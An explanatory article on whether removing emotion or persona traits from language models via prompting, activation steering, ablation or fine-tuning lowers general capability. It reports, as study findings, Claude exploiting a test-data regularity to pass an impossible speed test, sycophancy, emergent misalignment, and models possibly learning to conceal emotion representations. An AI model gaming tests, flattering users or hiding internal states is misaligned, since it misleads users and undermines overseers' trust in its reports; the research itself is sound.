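# Does removing emotional or persona features from a language model reduce its general capabilities?

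## What it means to remove a trait from a language model

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. Companies turn these networks into chatbots, some of which flatter the user, console them, or write as though distressed by a failing task. Developers often want less of this behaviour. OpenAI rolled back an update to its GPT-4o model after widespread reports of excessive flattery, according to *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes Google's Gemini models expressing extreme distress over hard coding tasks, and mentions that Gemini 2.5 Pro's panicked remarks while playing Pokémon seemed to coincide with worse decisions.

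A trait is a stable tendency in how a language model responds. Developers who remove one do not want to lower the model's general capability, meaning its performance on tasks that do not call for the trait, such as mathematics, factual questions, coding and following instructions. A trait is separable if developers can remove it without lowering general capability. It is entangled with a capability if the two share representations or computations, so that removing one damages the other. Whether traits are separable determines how freely developers can adjust a chatbot's character. It also bears on whether that character is a superficial addition to a reasoning system or part of how the system works.

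### How a model comes to have traits

In pretraining, the first of two main training phases, the network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of mostly human text. Marks and colleagues point out that this requires a wide range of abilities. To continue a page that begins "What is 347 × 28?" with a worked solution, a network needs some grasp of multiplication. To continue a story in which David secretly wants the job that his friend Linda has asked him to recommend her for, it needs a working model of David's motives. The network therefore learns arithmetic and character through the same task and stores both in the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts). That makes entanglement plausible, though two skills can share a network without sharing much of the computation inside it.

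A model's persona is the character it presents, and a chatbot's default is the assistant persona. In post-training, developers train the network on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", adjusting the weights until the Assistant's replies suit them. Marks and colleagues argue that this mostly selects and refines one of the many characters the network can already portray. Part of their evidence is that tools for breaking a network's internal activity into recognisable features usually still work after post-training, even when researchers fitted them beforehand. They caution that inherited features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would bias the evidence toward their view.

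Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to respond warmly and empathetically, but in its post introducing the *persona selection model*, the company says that human-like behaviour seems to be the default and that it would not know how to train an assistant that lacked it. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training, using internal measures of 171 emotion concepts. The emotional profile stayed broadly the same (a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones), but shifted towards "brooding" and "gloomy" and away from "playful" and "enthusiastic". The comparison assumes that each measure means the same thing in both versions of the model.

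If one network can portray many characters, its knowledge presumably belongs to the network, and changing the character should leave that knowledge alone. But the network also predicts how able a character is, so changing the character could still change its test scores. Marks and colleagues distinguish errors that an author deliberately writes into a character's lines from errors that the author makes out of ignorance. Either kind could lower test scores after a trait is removed, because the network could be portraying a less able character or could have lost the knowledge itself.

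### Expression, emotion concepts, warmth, sycophancy and persona

Making a model "less emotional" can mean several different things, and an experiment on one may show little about the others.

Emotional expression is what appears in the text, such as an exclamation, an apology or a statement of distress. An internal emotion concept is a pattern in the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer for each piece of text. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) cautions that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a fictional character or to the user. The presence of the pattern also doesn't establish that the model feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) disputes even Anthropic's phrase "functional emotions", arguing that Claude's representations alter its output without reorganising attention, decision speed and motivation as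 emotions do in animals.

A language model's internal representation of an emotion can affect its behaviour without showing in its text. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude a programming task with a speed test that no honest solution could pass. Without intervention, the model exploited a regularity in the test data in 30% of runs. When the researchers slightly strengthened its internal representation of desperation, it did so in every run, yet the transcript they print contains no sign of desperation. A developer who trained the model not to sound desperate might therefore leave the representation that drove the behaviour unchanged.

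Warmth is a caring, friendly and validating manner. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. A doctor can be warm while delivering an unwelcome diagnosis, so the two are distinct in principle, but they seem closely linked in Claude. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the "loving" concept was especially active in the sycophantic parts of replies. Weakening it made the model less sycophantic but harsher. The concept was also active when users described a bereavement or a child's first steps, where a kind reply is appropriate. Experiments that retrain models to be warmer test this connection more directly.

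A persona is made up of many traits, and it has a structure that researchers can map. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, instructed three open models of 27 to 70 billion parameters to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. Between 4 and 19 axes, depending on the model, captured 70% of the variation among roles. The main axis ran from fantastical characters to evaluators and consultants, and the default assistant sat almost at the far end of it. For Gemma 2 27B, where Lu and colleagues could also examine the version without post-training, nearly identical axes were already there. (Single traits such as sycophancy have directions of their own, which researchers call persona vectors.)

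Lu and colleagues found that the persona axes accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chat replies, and they think the rest probably carries content and syntax. A persona edit could therefore leave reasoning intact, although even a small share of the variation could carry something that reasoning depends on. They also found that models pushed hard away from the assistant end often took up a mystical, theatrical style. This suggests that removing one persona tends to produce another, so a fair test has to measure how capable the replacement is.

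### Three ways to remove a trait

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods of changing a model's behaviour by whether they alter the input, the activations or the weights.

Instructions alter only the input. A developer adds a line such as "do not flatter the user" to the text that precedes every conversation. The weights do not change, every representation of flattery remains available, and deleting the line restores the old behaviour. Instructions are unreliable because their effect depends on wording and on the order of examples. They also work by asking the model for a different character, which is how Lu and colleagues produced their 275 roles.

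Edits to activations also leave the weights unchanged. The researcher changes the numbers at one or more layers while the model runs, and can switch the change off at any time. Layers before the edit still compute the trait, and the edit overwrites or counteracts what they pass on. Ostermann and colleagues rate such methods as specific and easy to reverse, based on existing studies rather than new experiments. They also warn that an edit aimed at one concept can disturb others, because a single activation often encodes many concepts.

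Fine-tuning changes a model's weights through further training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply examples of the replies they want and train the model to make those replies more probable. In preference training, they supply comparisons between replies. One version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate model to score replies and then trains the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no scoring model. It takes pairs of replies to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one, using a frozen copy of the original model as a reference to limit how far the new model departs from it. The changes made by fine-tuning persist across all conversations and are hard to undo. Fine-tuning can also cause catastrophic forgetting, where the model loses older skills that the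 new examples do not cover. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a variant that uses less computing power and memory, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones.

It is harder to say what fine-tuning leaves in place, because training rewards only the visible reply. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model to suppress emotional expression may leave the negative emotion concepts intact and teach the model to conceal them. *The persona selection model* gives a different reason for a similar worry. If developers train a generally warm assistant to deny having emotions, the network may infer that the character has emotions and hides them, and so portray someone less honest in general. This is a prediction, and fine-tuning on different examples might avoid that outcome. Still, the absence of a trait from a fine-tuned model's replies is weaker evidence of removal than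 it looks.

### Directions, steering and ablation

Edits to activations rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes many concepts as directions in the space of its activations, with each concept varying along its direction. Ostermann and colleagues need only a weak version, in which the linear picture is approximate but good enough for interventions to work.

The usual way to find a direction is to collect one set of texts that show the trait, $D_+$, and another that do not, $D_-$, and to subtract one average activation from the other. In the notation of *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), slightly adapted, with $h(p)$ for the activation on text $p$:

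$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p \in D_+} h(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{p \in D_-} h(p)$$

Dividing $v$ by its length gives a direction $u$ of length 1, as *Selective Steering* (2026) explains. Researchers can compute a candidate direction for every layer and text position, then choose among them, as in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026).

The method depends on the two sets differing in the trait and little else. For their emotion concepts, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write 1,200 short stories per emotion, averaged the activations from the fiftieth token onwards, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They then found the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral transcripts, and removed those from each emotion direction. Without that step, the "fear" direction could have partly reflected topic or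 style.

With a direction in hand there are two standard operations, both of which *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) sets out. Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha u$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. Ablation deletes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

Here $h \cdot u$ is the dot product: multiply the matching entries and add up the results.

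Ablating a trait can unintentionally affect other abilities, as an example with two numbers in place of several thousand shows. Let the activation be $h = (3, 4)$ and the trait direction $u = (1, 0)$. Then $h \cdot u = 3$, and ablation leaves $(0, 4)$. Suppose that a later part of the model, one that matters for arithmetic, takes the dot product of the activation with $(0, 1)$. The result is 4 both before and after the edit. If that part uses $(0.6, 0.8)$ instead, the result falls from $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 4 = 5.0$ to $0.8 \times 4 = 3.2$, because this direction overlaps with the trait direction and ablation removes the shared part.

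If a capability reads the activation $h$ along a direction $w$, ablating the trait direction $u$ lowers the reading by $(h \cdot u)(w \cdot u)$. The first factor is how strongly the trait is present in the activation, and the second is how much the two directions overlap. In the example, they are 3 and 0.6. If either factor is zero, ablation causes no direct loss.

Steering behaves differently, because it subtracts the same amount whether or not the trait is there. Take an activation with no trait in it, $(0, 4)$. Ablation leaves it alone. Steering with $\alpha = -3$ turns it into $(-3, 4)$, and the reading along $(0.6, 0.8)$ falls from 3.2 to 1.4. On a mathematics problem that involves no flattery at all, a steered model can therefore lose something that an ablated one keeps. (Real models are less tidy. Zero along a direction does not always mean that the trait is absent, and for that reason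 researchers sometimes substitute an average value instead of zero.)

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used five methods to look for the direction that separates positive from negative text in GPT-2 small, an early model. The resulting directions overlapped with one another by 0.73 to 0.99, while a random direction overlapped with them by at most 0.024. Unrelated directions have almost no overlap in a space with that many dimensions, so a large overlap between a trait and a capability would be a sign that the model represents them partly in the same way. Concepts in a trained model are not random directions, however, so the overlap between any given pair has to be measured rather than assumed to be small.

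The same study shows why the choice of test matters. In models of at most 2.8 billion parameters, ablating the sentiment direction removed 76% of the above-chance accuracy on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. But this task requires exactly the information that the edit deleted. The result shows that the models use the direction to classify sentiment, but not whether removing it made them worse at anything else.

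### The tests

Six benchmarks come up repeatedly in experiments on trait removal.

- MMLU consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects.
- MMLU-Pro is a harder successor with up to ten options per question and more problems that require reasoning.
- GSM8K contains about 8,500 school-level arithmetic word problems, each of which takes several steps.
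- IFEval gives instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a ban on commas.
- EQ-Bench, in its original form, has the model read a dialogue and rate how intensely a character feels several emotions; later versions use conversations that another model grades.
- EmoBench uses multiple-choice questions about written scenarios, on what a person feels and why, and on the most effective way to respond.

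The first four benchmarks measure general capability, whichever of the traits above is removed. EQ-Bench and EmoBench require an understanding of emotion, so a lower score on them after someone deletes an emotion concept is more like the film-review result than a loss of reasoning. None of the six directly measures coherence, meaning whether longer text stays fluent, on topic and free of repetition. Researchers have to check coherence separately, because a model can pick the right option on MMLU and still be incoherent in conversation.

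## What a loss of capability would and would not prove

A chatbot's score on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, might fall after researchers delete its warmth direction. That would not prove that the model needs warmth to do arithmetic. The drop could also come from a change in the model's character, or from an edit so crude that deleting any direction would have done as much harm. If the score doesn't change, warmth may be separable from arithmetic ability, or the edit may not have worked.

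### Four ways a trait could relate to a capability

The simplest possibility is that the trait is a separate component. The model would compute its answer and its manner separately and combine them only when writing the reply. Researchers could then remove, strengthen or reverse the trait, and the GSM8K score would fall no more than after any other edit of the same size.

The trait and the capability may instead share representations, as in the overlap case of the two-number example. Either deleting the trait or adding more of it then changes the input to the arithmetic. Training adjusted the later layers to the values they normally receive, so too much of the trait may do as much harm as too little. Flipping the trait to its opposite moves the input twice as far as deleting it, so flipping should cause a larger loss on the same tasks.

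It could also be that the persona governs which abilities the model expresses. Without warmth, the network would portray a different and perhaps less able character. A brusque professor would do the arithmetic as well as before, and a sulky teenager might not bother. If this is the cause of a lower score, the loss should be recoverable. Asking the edited model to answer as an expert mathematician would should bring the score back, even with the edit still in place. (The unedited model has to get the same instruction, since it might improve too.)

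Finally, a trait and another behaviour may go together only because they did so in the training data. Warmth and agreement are the most likely example, since friendly people in ordinary text tend to agree with whoever they are talking to. A warmer model would then be less accurate when the user asserts something false, but just as good at a GSM8K problem, where the user hasn't suggested an answer. Developers could test this by training on replies that break the pattern, such as kind ones that correct the user. If this training separates warmth from agreement without making the model less capable, then neither trait depended on the other.

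| Account | Remove the trait | Strengthen the trait | Reverse the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate component | No loss beyond that from a random edit | No loss beyond that from a random edit | No loss beyond that from a random edit |
| Shared representations | Loss on tasks that use the shared part | Gain or loss on those tasks | Larger loss on those tasks |
| Persona governs expression | Depends on the character that takes over; instructions can undo a loss | Depends on how able such characters usually are | No loss if the opposite character is equally able |
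| Correlation from training | Linked behaviour weakens; other scores hold | Linked behaviour grows; other scores hold | Linked behaviour may flip, as in needless disagreement |

More than one of these accounts could be true of the same model. If removing a trait reduces capability, either shared representations or a change of persona could explain the loss, so experiments that only remove a trait are less informative than ones that also strengthen and reverse it.

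### Persona vectors and shared circuitry

Beckmann and Butlin (2026) develop a version of the persona account in *Where is the Mind?*, a philosophical paper about which entity in a language model, if any, counts as a mind. They propose that persona vectors act as gateways. On this view, a model already contains many circuits (chains of features that lead from an input to an output), and its position along a persona vector determines which of them are used. In a footnote, they also hypothesize that different personas largely share the same circuits and that persona vectors adjust how those circuits operate. They reason that a network of fixed size can represent more if it reuses circuits and reserves only a few directions for what is specific to each persona.

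Beckmann and Butlin's main evidence for gateways is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes it malicious in general, so that it gives sinister answers even to questions about politics or dinner guests. Examples of insecure code could hardly have taught it those answers, so the circuits behind them must have existed already, and the training must have moved the model to a setting where it uses them. Beckmann and Butlin also point out that steering towards a persona works in a narrow band of central layers and has essentially no effect in late ones. A gateway would behave like this, because it has to be set before the circuits it selects have run.

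Neither observation favours shared circuits over separate ones, because a switch between two entirely separate sets of circuits would also have to act early, and narrow training could flip it just as easily. Representations that keep their role when the persona changes are better evidence of sharing. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Gilg and colleagues on a direction that tracks how much a model likes a task. In the default assistant, this direction is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for composing a phishing email. When the model takes on an evil persona, the same direction becomes strongly active for phishing. So the two personas share at least the representation of preference, even though they prefer different tasks.

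There are other reasons to be cautious about the hypothesis. Elsewhere in the paper, Beckmann and Butlin write that "dedicated mechanisms" support the assistant and evil personas, which seems to conflict with the footnote unless only the directions are dedicated. They concede that the evidence for a compact space of personas comes from a single study, the role-mapping experiment by Lu and colleagues. They also cite no direct test of the hypothesis, which would compare the circuits that two personas use on the same arithmetic problem.

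If the hypothesis is right, deleting a persona vector would leave the arithmetic circuits in place, and a lower score would mean that the model was using them badly. Permanent damage would then be less likely, but the edit could still disturb many abilities at once, because the direction modulates circuits they share. Beckmann and Butlin also cite a finding that the direction separating true claims from false ones depends on the persona. If so, changing the persona could affect factual answers as well as tone. The size of this effect may depend on how deep the change goes. In another study they cite, models that convincingly played historical figures kept their representations of truth largely intact, whereas emergent misalignment altered them more broadly.

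### The logic of lesion studies

Neuropsychologists have long tried to infer how a mind works from what it loses after damage. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, traces the reasoning to Hans-Lukas Teuber, who in 1955 considered patients with damage to the temporal lobes. They had trouble telling things apart by sight but not by touch. This pattern, in which one ability suffers and another is spared, is called a single dissociation. It doesn't show that the temporal lobes are specifically for vision, because the visual task might just be easier to disrupt. The psychologist Tim Shallice gave the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones, which nobody would take as evidence that the brain has a separate system for rare words.

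The same illusion could occur with a language model. If an edit lowers the model's GSM8K score but not its accuracy at classifying film reviews, the reason may be that multi-step arithmetic is harder and fails first.

Teuber's remedy was a double dissociation, in which a second patient shows the reverse pattern. The patient HM could repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. Another patient, KF, could recall only the first of two digits, yet his long-term learning was normal. Most psychologists in the 1960s believed that everything reaches long-term memory through short-term memory, which would have made KF's case impossible. The two cases together shifted opinion towards a model with more than one route. The equivalent in a language model would be one edit that removes a trait such as warmth but spares arithmetic, and another that does the reverse.

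Even this pattern can mislead if researchers only compare the two abilities within each damaged system. In an invented example, a light edit leaves a model with scores of 80 for arithmetic and 60 for warmth, and a heavier version of the same edit leaves it with 20 and 40. The lightly edited model is better at arithmetic than at warmth and the heavily edited one is the reverse, but they differ only in how much of the same damage they have. Shallice's solution was to compare the patients with each other on each task. The lightly edited model scores higher on both tasks, so this is not a real double dissociation, which would require each model to score higher than the other on one of them.

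Even a properly defined double dissociation doesn't prove that there are separate modules. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, damaged an artificial network that had learned to read words. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones, so they benefited more from the network's recurrent connections, which feed activity back into it, and depended less on its feed-forward connections. Damage to the feed-forward connections mostly impaired the reading of abstract words, and damage to the recurrent connections mostly impaired the reading of concrete words, although the network had no module for either kind. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, makes a similar point about two tasks whose mechanisms overlap almost completely.

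Chance can also produce a double dissociation. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, obtained apparent double dissociations from a network with a single mechanism and attributed them to the tails of the bell curve of its performance. If researchers damage a network often enough, some of the damage will by chance impair one task more than the other.

Davies accepts all this but thinks it refutes only a claim that few neuropsychologists ever made, that a double dissociation entails separate modules. For Davies, a double dissociation supports separate modules when they explain the whole pattern of results better than the alternatives do, which is how evidence works in the rest of science. Kadlec and van Rooij look for a stricter pattern called a reversed association, in which two scores rise together across some conditions and move in opposite directions across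 others. They argue that this pattern is enough to infer at least two processes.

Losing two functions together is also ambiguous evidence. Unrelated functions may sit close together in the brain, so that one injury damages both. Similarly, an edit aimed at one concept in a language model can disturb another.

Researchers who work on models have some advantages over neurologists. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) notes that removal in a model is exact, verifiable and reproducible, while a stroke is none of these. Researchers can also try to undo the damage. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) combines ablation with steering, partly to find out whether subtracting a direction can reverse the effects of a simulated lesion. If it can, that would suggest that the edit had suppressed an ability without destroying it.

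The comparison with brains has limits. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found that damaged models show the same symptoms as people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury, but in very different combinations. It warns against equating parts of a model with areas of the brain. According to *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026), earlier work often measured damage with broad benchmarks, which made it difficult to connect a component to a specific function. MMLU is also a broad benchmark, so if a model scored lower after its warmth was removed, it would be difficult to tell which function had been damaged.

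### Patients with normal test scores and poor judgement

The closest human case to removing emotion from a reasoning system is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets. *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) describes patients with this damage who had normal IQ, language, attention, working memory, factual learning and performance on logical problems. But they had difficulty planning a working day, chose unsuitable friends and partners, and lost money and social standing. They also showed and felt less emotion in situations that would normally call for it.

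Damasio proposed that the missing emotion caused the bad decisions. He argued that when a situation resembles an earlier one, the ventromedial cortex reactivates the bodily state that went with it, or the brain's simulation of that state. This "somatic marker" labels an option as good or bad, so the person has fewer options to reason through deliberately. Without markers, the options look almost equal, and the person has to compare them all by logic, which is slow and error-prone.

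For years no laboratory test detected the problem, until the Iowa Gambling Task did. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) describes the task in detail. Players draw 100 cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but lose $250 overall for every ten cards, while the other two pay $50 a card and gain $250 overall. In the original experiment, 44 healthy people learned to prefer the profitable decks and six patients did not. In a later experiment, healthy players developed a skin response (a sign of slight sweating) before they drew from a losing deck, but the patients did not.

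If Damasio is right, a system can lose its emotions, pass every standard test and still make bad decisions. Unchanged scores on MMLU and GSM8K would then be weak evidence that an edit was harmless, because neither benchmark tests whether the model can plan under uncertainty or abandon a failing approach.

Researchers dispute whether Damasio is right. Maia and McClelland questioned healthy players more closely and found that those who chose well nearly always knew, consciously and fairly accurately, which decks were good. Their skin responses might therefore have resulted from this knowledge and played no part in their choices. Damasio's colleagues in Iowa replied that markers must be emotional but can be conscious. A more direct test is to study people whose brains receive less feedback from the body. Six patients with pure autonomic failure, which abolishes many bodily responses, did better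 at the task than healthy people, and patients with spinal injuries in the neck did no worse. Defenders can answer that other signals still reached the brain, or that the brain simulated the bodily responses. Dunn and colleagues object that such replies make the hypothesis very difficult to disprove.

The objection most relevant to language models is that the patients had lost other abilities too. The losing decks look attractive for the first few cards, so a player has to learn to prefer them and then reverse that preference. Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards to remove the early advantage, and patients with ventromedial damage then performed as well as healthy people. The injury had impaired their ability to reverse what they had learned, and that alone might explain the original result. Similarly, deleting a "fear" direction from a model might also remove some general mechanism for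 changing strategy, in which case a drop in performance would be weak evidence about the role of fear.

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) can improve decisions. In an investment game that Dunn and colleagues describe, patients did better than healthy people because earlier wins and losses affected them less. *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (2024) studied 23 people with various brain lesions and found that ventromedial damage was associated with a weaker tendency to stick with a goal after it would have been better to switch. Whether removing a trait counts as a loss of capability can therefore depend on the task.

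### What a good test requires

Researchers should first check that the edit reduced the trait, using new prompts and ideally judges who don't know which version of the model wrote which reply. Without this check, a perfect capability score may only mean that the edit did nothing, which is a real possibility because steering works only in some layers. Researchers should look for the trait in the model's activations as well as its replies.

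The edit must also be active during the capability test, and edits often apply to only some parts of a conversation. In a small, preliminary experiment, Beckmann and Butlin used a conversation that gradually leads the model Qwen 3 32B to claim it is conscious. They held its activations near the assistant end of the main persona axis, but only while the model was writing. During the user's turns, activations along that axis were almost the same as without the intervention. GSM8K problems appear in the user's turn, so an edit like this would barely affect how the model reads them. If researchers score MMLU by the first letter the model would write, an edit that starts with the model's own words may never take effect. Ablation also does nothing where the trait is absent, so it helps to report how much the edit changed the activations on the test questions.

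Any edit does some harm, so researchers need to compare the trait edit with random edits of equal size. Teuber suggested that a brain lesion may have both a specific effect, which depends on its location, and a general effect, which depends on its size. Researchers can use random edits to estimate the general effect, but they need more than one because a single random direction may be unusually harmless or damaging, as Juola and Plunkett's bell curve illustrates.

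Ablating a trait direction and ablating a random direction may not be edits of equal size. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, an activation typically has only about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or one sixty-fourth, of its length along a random direction, so deleting that direction hardly changes the activation. Deleting an active trait direction may change it a lot. A fair comparison moves the activation by the same distance in both cases, because otherwise the trait edit will look specifically harmful just because it was bigger.

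Researchers also have to test several edit strengths. Strong enough steering makes a model incoherent whatever the direction, so a loss at one extreme setting is uninformative. Plotting the trait and the capability against the strength of the edit is more useful. If sycophancy mostly disappears before the GSM8K score begins to fall, developers can remove most of it with little loss of the capability tested. If the two decline together from the start, and random edits of the same size do less harm, entanglement becomes more plausible.

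The hardest requirement is to rule out compensation. Neuropsychologists generally assume that brain damage removes components without adding new ones, but Davies notes that a patient may still manage a task by using the remaining components in new ways. A language model might do the same. Its arithmetic could normally depend on the trait direction but draw on another source of the same information once that direction is removed. The arithmetic score would not drop, and researchers would wrongly conclude that arithmetic had never depended on the trait direction.

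A removed trait can also come back. In a second preliminary experiment, Beckmann and Butlin edited only the stored activations from the model's earlier turns. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times before the edit and a language model all ten times after it. So a model's persona depends partly on stored activations from earlier in the conversation, and an edit that leaves them unchanged could let the trait return in later replies. Editing every relevant layer and position, then checking whether the trait can still be detected downstream, reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

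### An invented example

The following figures are invented. A model answers 81% of the 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set correctly. After researchers ablate its warmth direction, it answers 78% correctly. If they instead make a random edit of equal size, it answers 79% correctly.

Removing warmth lowers the score by three points, but the random edit, which is unrelated to warmth, lowers it by two. Only the remaining point, or about 13 problems, could be specific to warmth.

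Each score is also uncertain, because a different set of 1,319 problems would have given a slightly different result. The standard error, which measures this uncertainty, is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.81 \times 0.19}{1319}} \approx 0.011$$

or 1.1 points, and it is about the same for the other two scores. Treating the scores as independent, the standard error of the difference between two of them is $\sqrt{1.1^2 + 1.1^2}$, or about 1.6 points. The gap between the warmth edit and the random edit is therefore smaller than its own standard error. A 95% confidence interval for the cost specific to warmth runs from about −2 to +4 points. The experiment has not shown such a cost, and it has not ruled out one of four points either. Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray, in *Wanted*, asked for the same discipline with neurological patients, arguing that researchers should establish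 a dissociation by statistical inference and not just by describing the scores.

Because both edited models attempted the same problems, the researchers can get more from the data by comparing the results problem by problem. The two models can be separated only by problems that one solves and the other fails. If there are 101 of these, with 57 solved only after the random edit and 44 only after the warmth edit, the difference of 13 is about 1.3 standard errors and could easily be chance. A difference of 13 would reach the conventional threshold of about two standard errors only if there were about 44 such problems or fewer. If each model were tested on different problems, confirming a one-point difference would take roughly 13,000 problems per model, ten times as many as the test set contains.

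## How much damage the editing itself does

Editing a model's activations can lower its test scores whatever trait the edit targets. Published drops range from almost nothing to an average of 20 percentage points. The size of the drop depends a lot on how strong the edit is and on whether the model has to write an answer or only pick one.

### Steering compared with prompting

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) compared asking a model for a behaviour with editing the model to produce it. The study tested Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, two open models from Meta, on 171 MMLU questions (three per subject). The models were told to write out their reasoning before choosing an option. The 14 target behaviours included being concise, diplomatic, humorous, and "emotional and empathetic".

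In one condition, the researchers added the behaviour to the prompt. In another, they left the prompt unchanged and used Goodfire's Auto Steer tool. Auto Steer generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds which of the model's internal features differ between them, and sets those features to new values. In a third condition they combined the two methods, and in a control condition they asked only the question. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, rated the answers out of 5 for coherence and for how well they showed the behaviour.

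| Condition | 8B accuracy | 8B coherence | 8B behaviour | 70B accuracy | 70B coherence | 70B behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 64.1% | 4.6 | 2.8 | 85.5% | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Prompting | 66.2% | 4.6 | 3.0 | 86.9% | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Auto Steer | 46.3% | 2.2 | 3.3 | 73.4% | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Both | 52.9% | 2.5 | 3.9 | 79.0% | 4.4 | 3.3 |

With prompting, accuracy was 66.25% on the smaller model and 86.88% on the larger one, about the same as in the control condition. With Auto Steer, it fell to 46.28% and 73.42%. The drop varied a lot between behaviours. On the smaller model, accuracy stayed near 61% when the researchers steered towards concise, diplomatic or persuasive answers, but it fell to 33.3% for emotional ones and 24.7% for "educational and accessible" ones, which is about what guessing would give. Some of the drop comes from the scoring, because an answer without the required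 tag counted as wrong and incoherent answers often lacked it. The model may therefore have been able to answer more questions correctly than its score indicates.

Sprejer and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the steering mechanism rather than the behaviours, because prompting for the same behaviours did not reduce accuracy. But prompting barely changed the behaviour. It raised the rating by 0.20 on the smaller model and 0.02 on the larger one, compared with 0.56 and 0.48 for Auto Steer. A model that did answer emotionally might have scored worse whether it was prompted or steered. The condition that combined prompting with Auto Steer is better evidence for their view. On the smaller model, it produced the most behaviour of any condition, yet accuracy was higher than with Auto Steer alone. If the behaviour itself caused the damage, accuracy should have been lower.

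Coherence and accuracy tended to fall together, but the correlation across individual answers was weak. It was 0.302 for the smaller model and 0.307 for the larger one, so coherence accounts for only about 9% of the variation in whether an answer was correct. Answers with coherence rated near 1 were correct 30–35% of the time, and answers rated 5 were correct 70–90% of the time. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that steering disrupts the reasoning itself as well as the wording. That may be true, but missing answer tags would produce some of this correlation even if the reasoning were intact.

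The 20-point loss was measured with one tool at its default strength, and the study had no random edits to compare it with. All 14 edits were meant to add a behaviour, so the figure may not apply to removing one. A similar pattern appears outside Auto Steer. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports an average coherence of 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting, and steered replies also scored much lower for staying on topic.

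### Collapse outside the usual range

Steering a model towards a persona can do more damage than steering it away. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both towards and away from six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate, and a defeatist one they call "loser". Coherence held up when they steered away from a persona, towards the model's ordinary neutral manner, until they suppressed the trait excessively, but it fell earlier and more steeply when they steered towards a persona. They attribute the difference to extreme personas lying outside the range of text the model normally produces.

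In one of their sample replies, a humorous answer about recycling, coherence collapsed as steering got stronger. It scored 78.3 out of 100 without steering, 45.6 at strength 1, 10.7 at strength 1.5 and 2.2 at strength 2, when the text was mostly the word "like" repeated. The humour score had also dropped by then, from 87.9 to 68.8, so past a certain strength the edit was weakening the trait it was supposed to add.

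This asymmetry is encouraging for anyone who wants to remove a trait, since removal usually pushes a model towards neutral. But the asymmetry may not hold for warmth.

 A chatbot's default manner is already warm, so taking the warmth away could itself move the model out of its usual range.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the collapse in coherence. MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5% for every persona except the hallucinating one, even at steering strengths that made free text incoherent. IFEval scores declined modestly, and only after the text had become incoherent. Izawa and colleagues also measured perplexity, or how poorly the unedited model predicts the steered text. In Qwen, perplexity rose by similar amounts in both steering directions, although coherence fell much faster in one of them.

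Multiple-choice tests may miss damage from editing because an answer can be as short as one letter, which leaves errors no room to build up. In a long reply, every odd word becomes part of the input for the next word. Perplexity measures how predictable text is, so it can miss nonsense such as the word "like" repeated fifty times, which is very predictable.

Sprejer and colleagues tested the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same benchmark and found a 20-point loss. They had the model write out its reasoning, which may be why the damage showed up. The steering methods also differed, so we can't tell from these two studies how much the written reasoning mattered.

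### Editing three attention heads

Izawa and colleagues think part of the damage comes from where edits are usually made. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP, which processes each position separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream, which is what most edits change. The residual stream mixes knowledge, syntax and style, so a persona direction measured there may include unrelated material, which a strong edit then amplifies.

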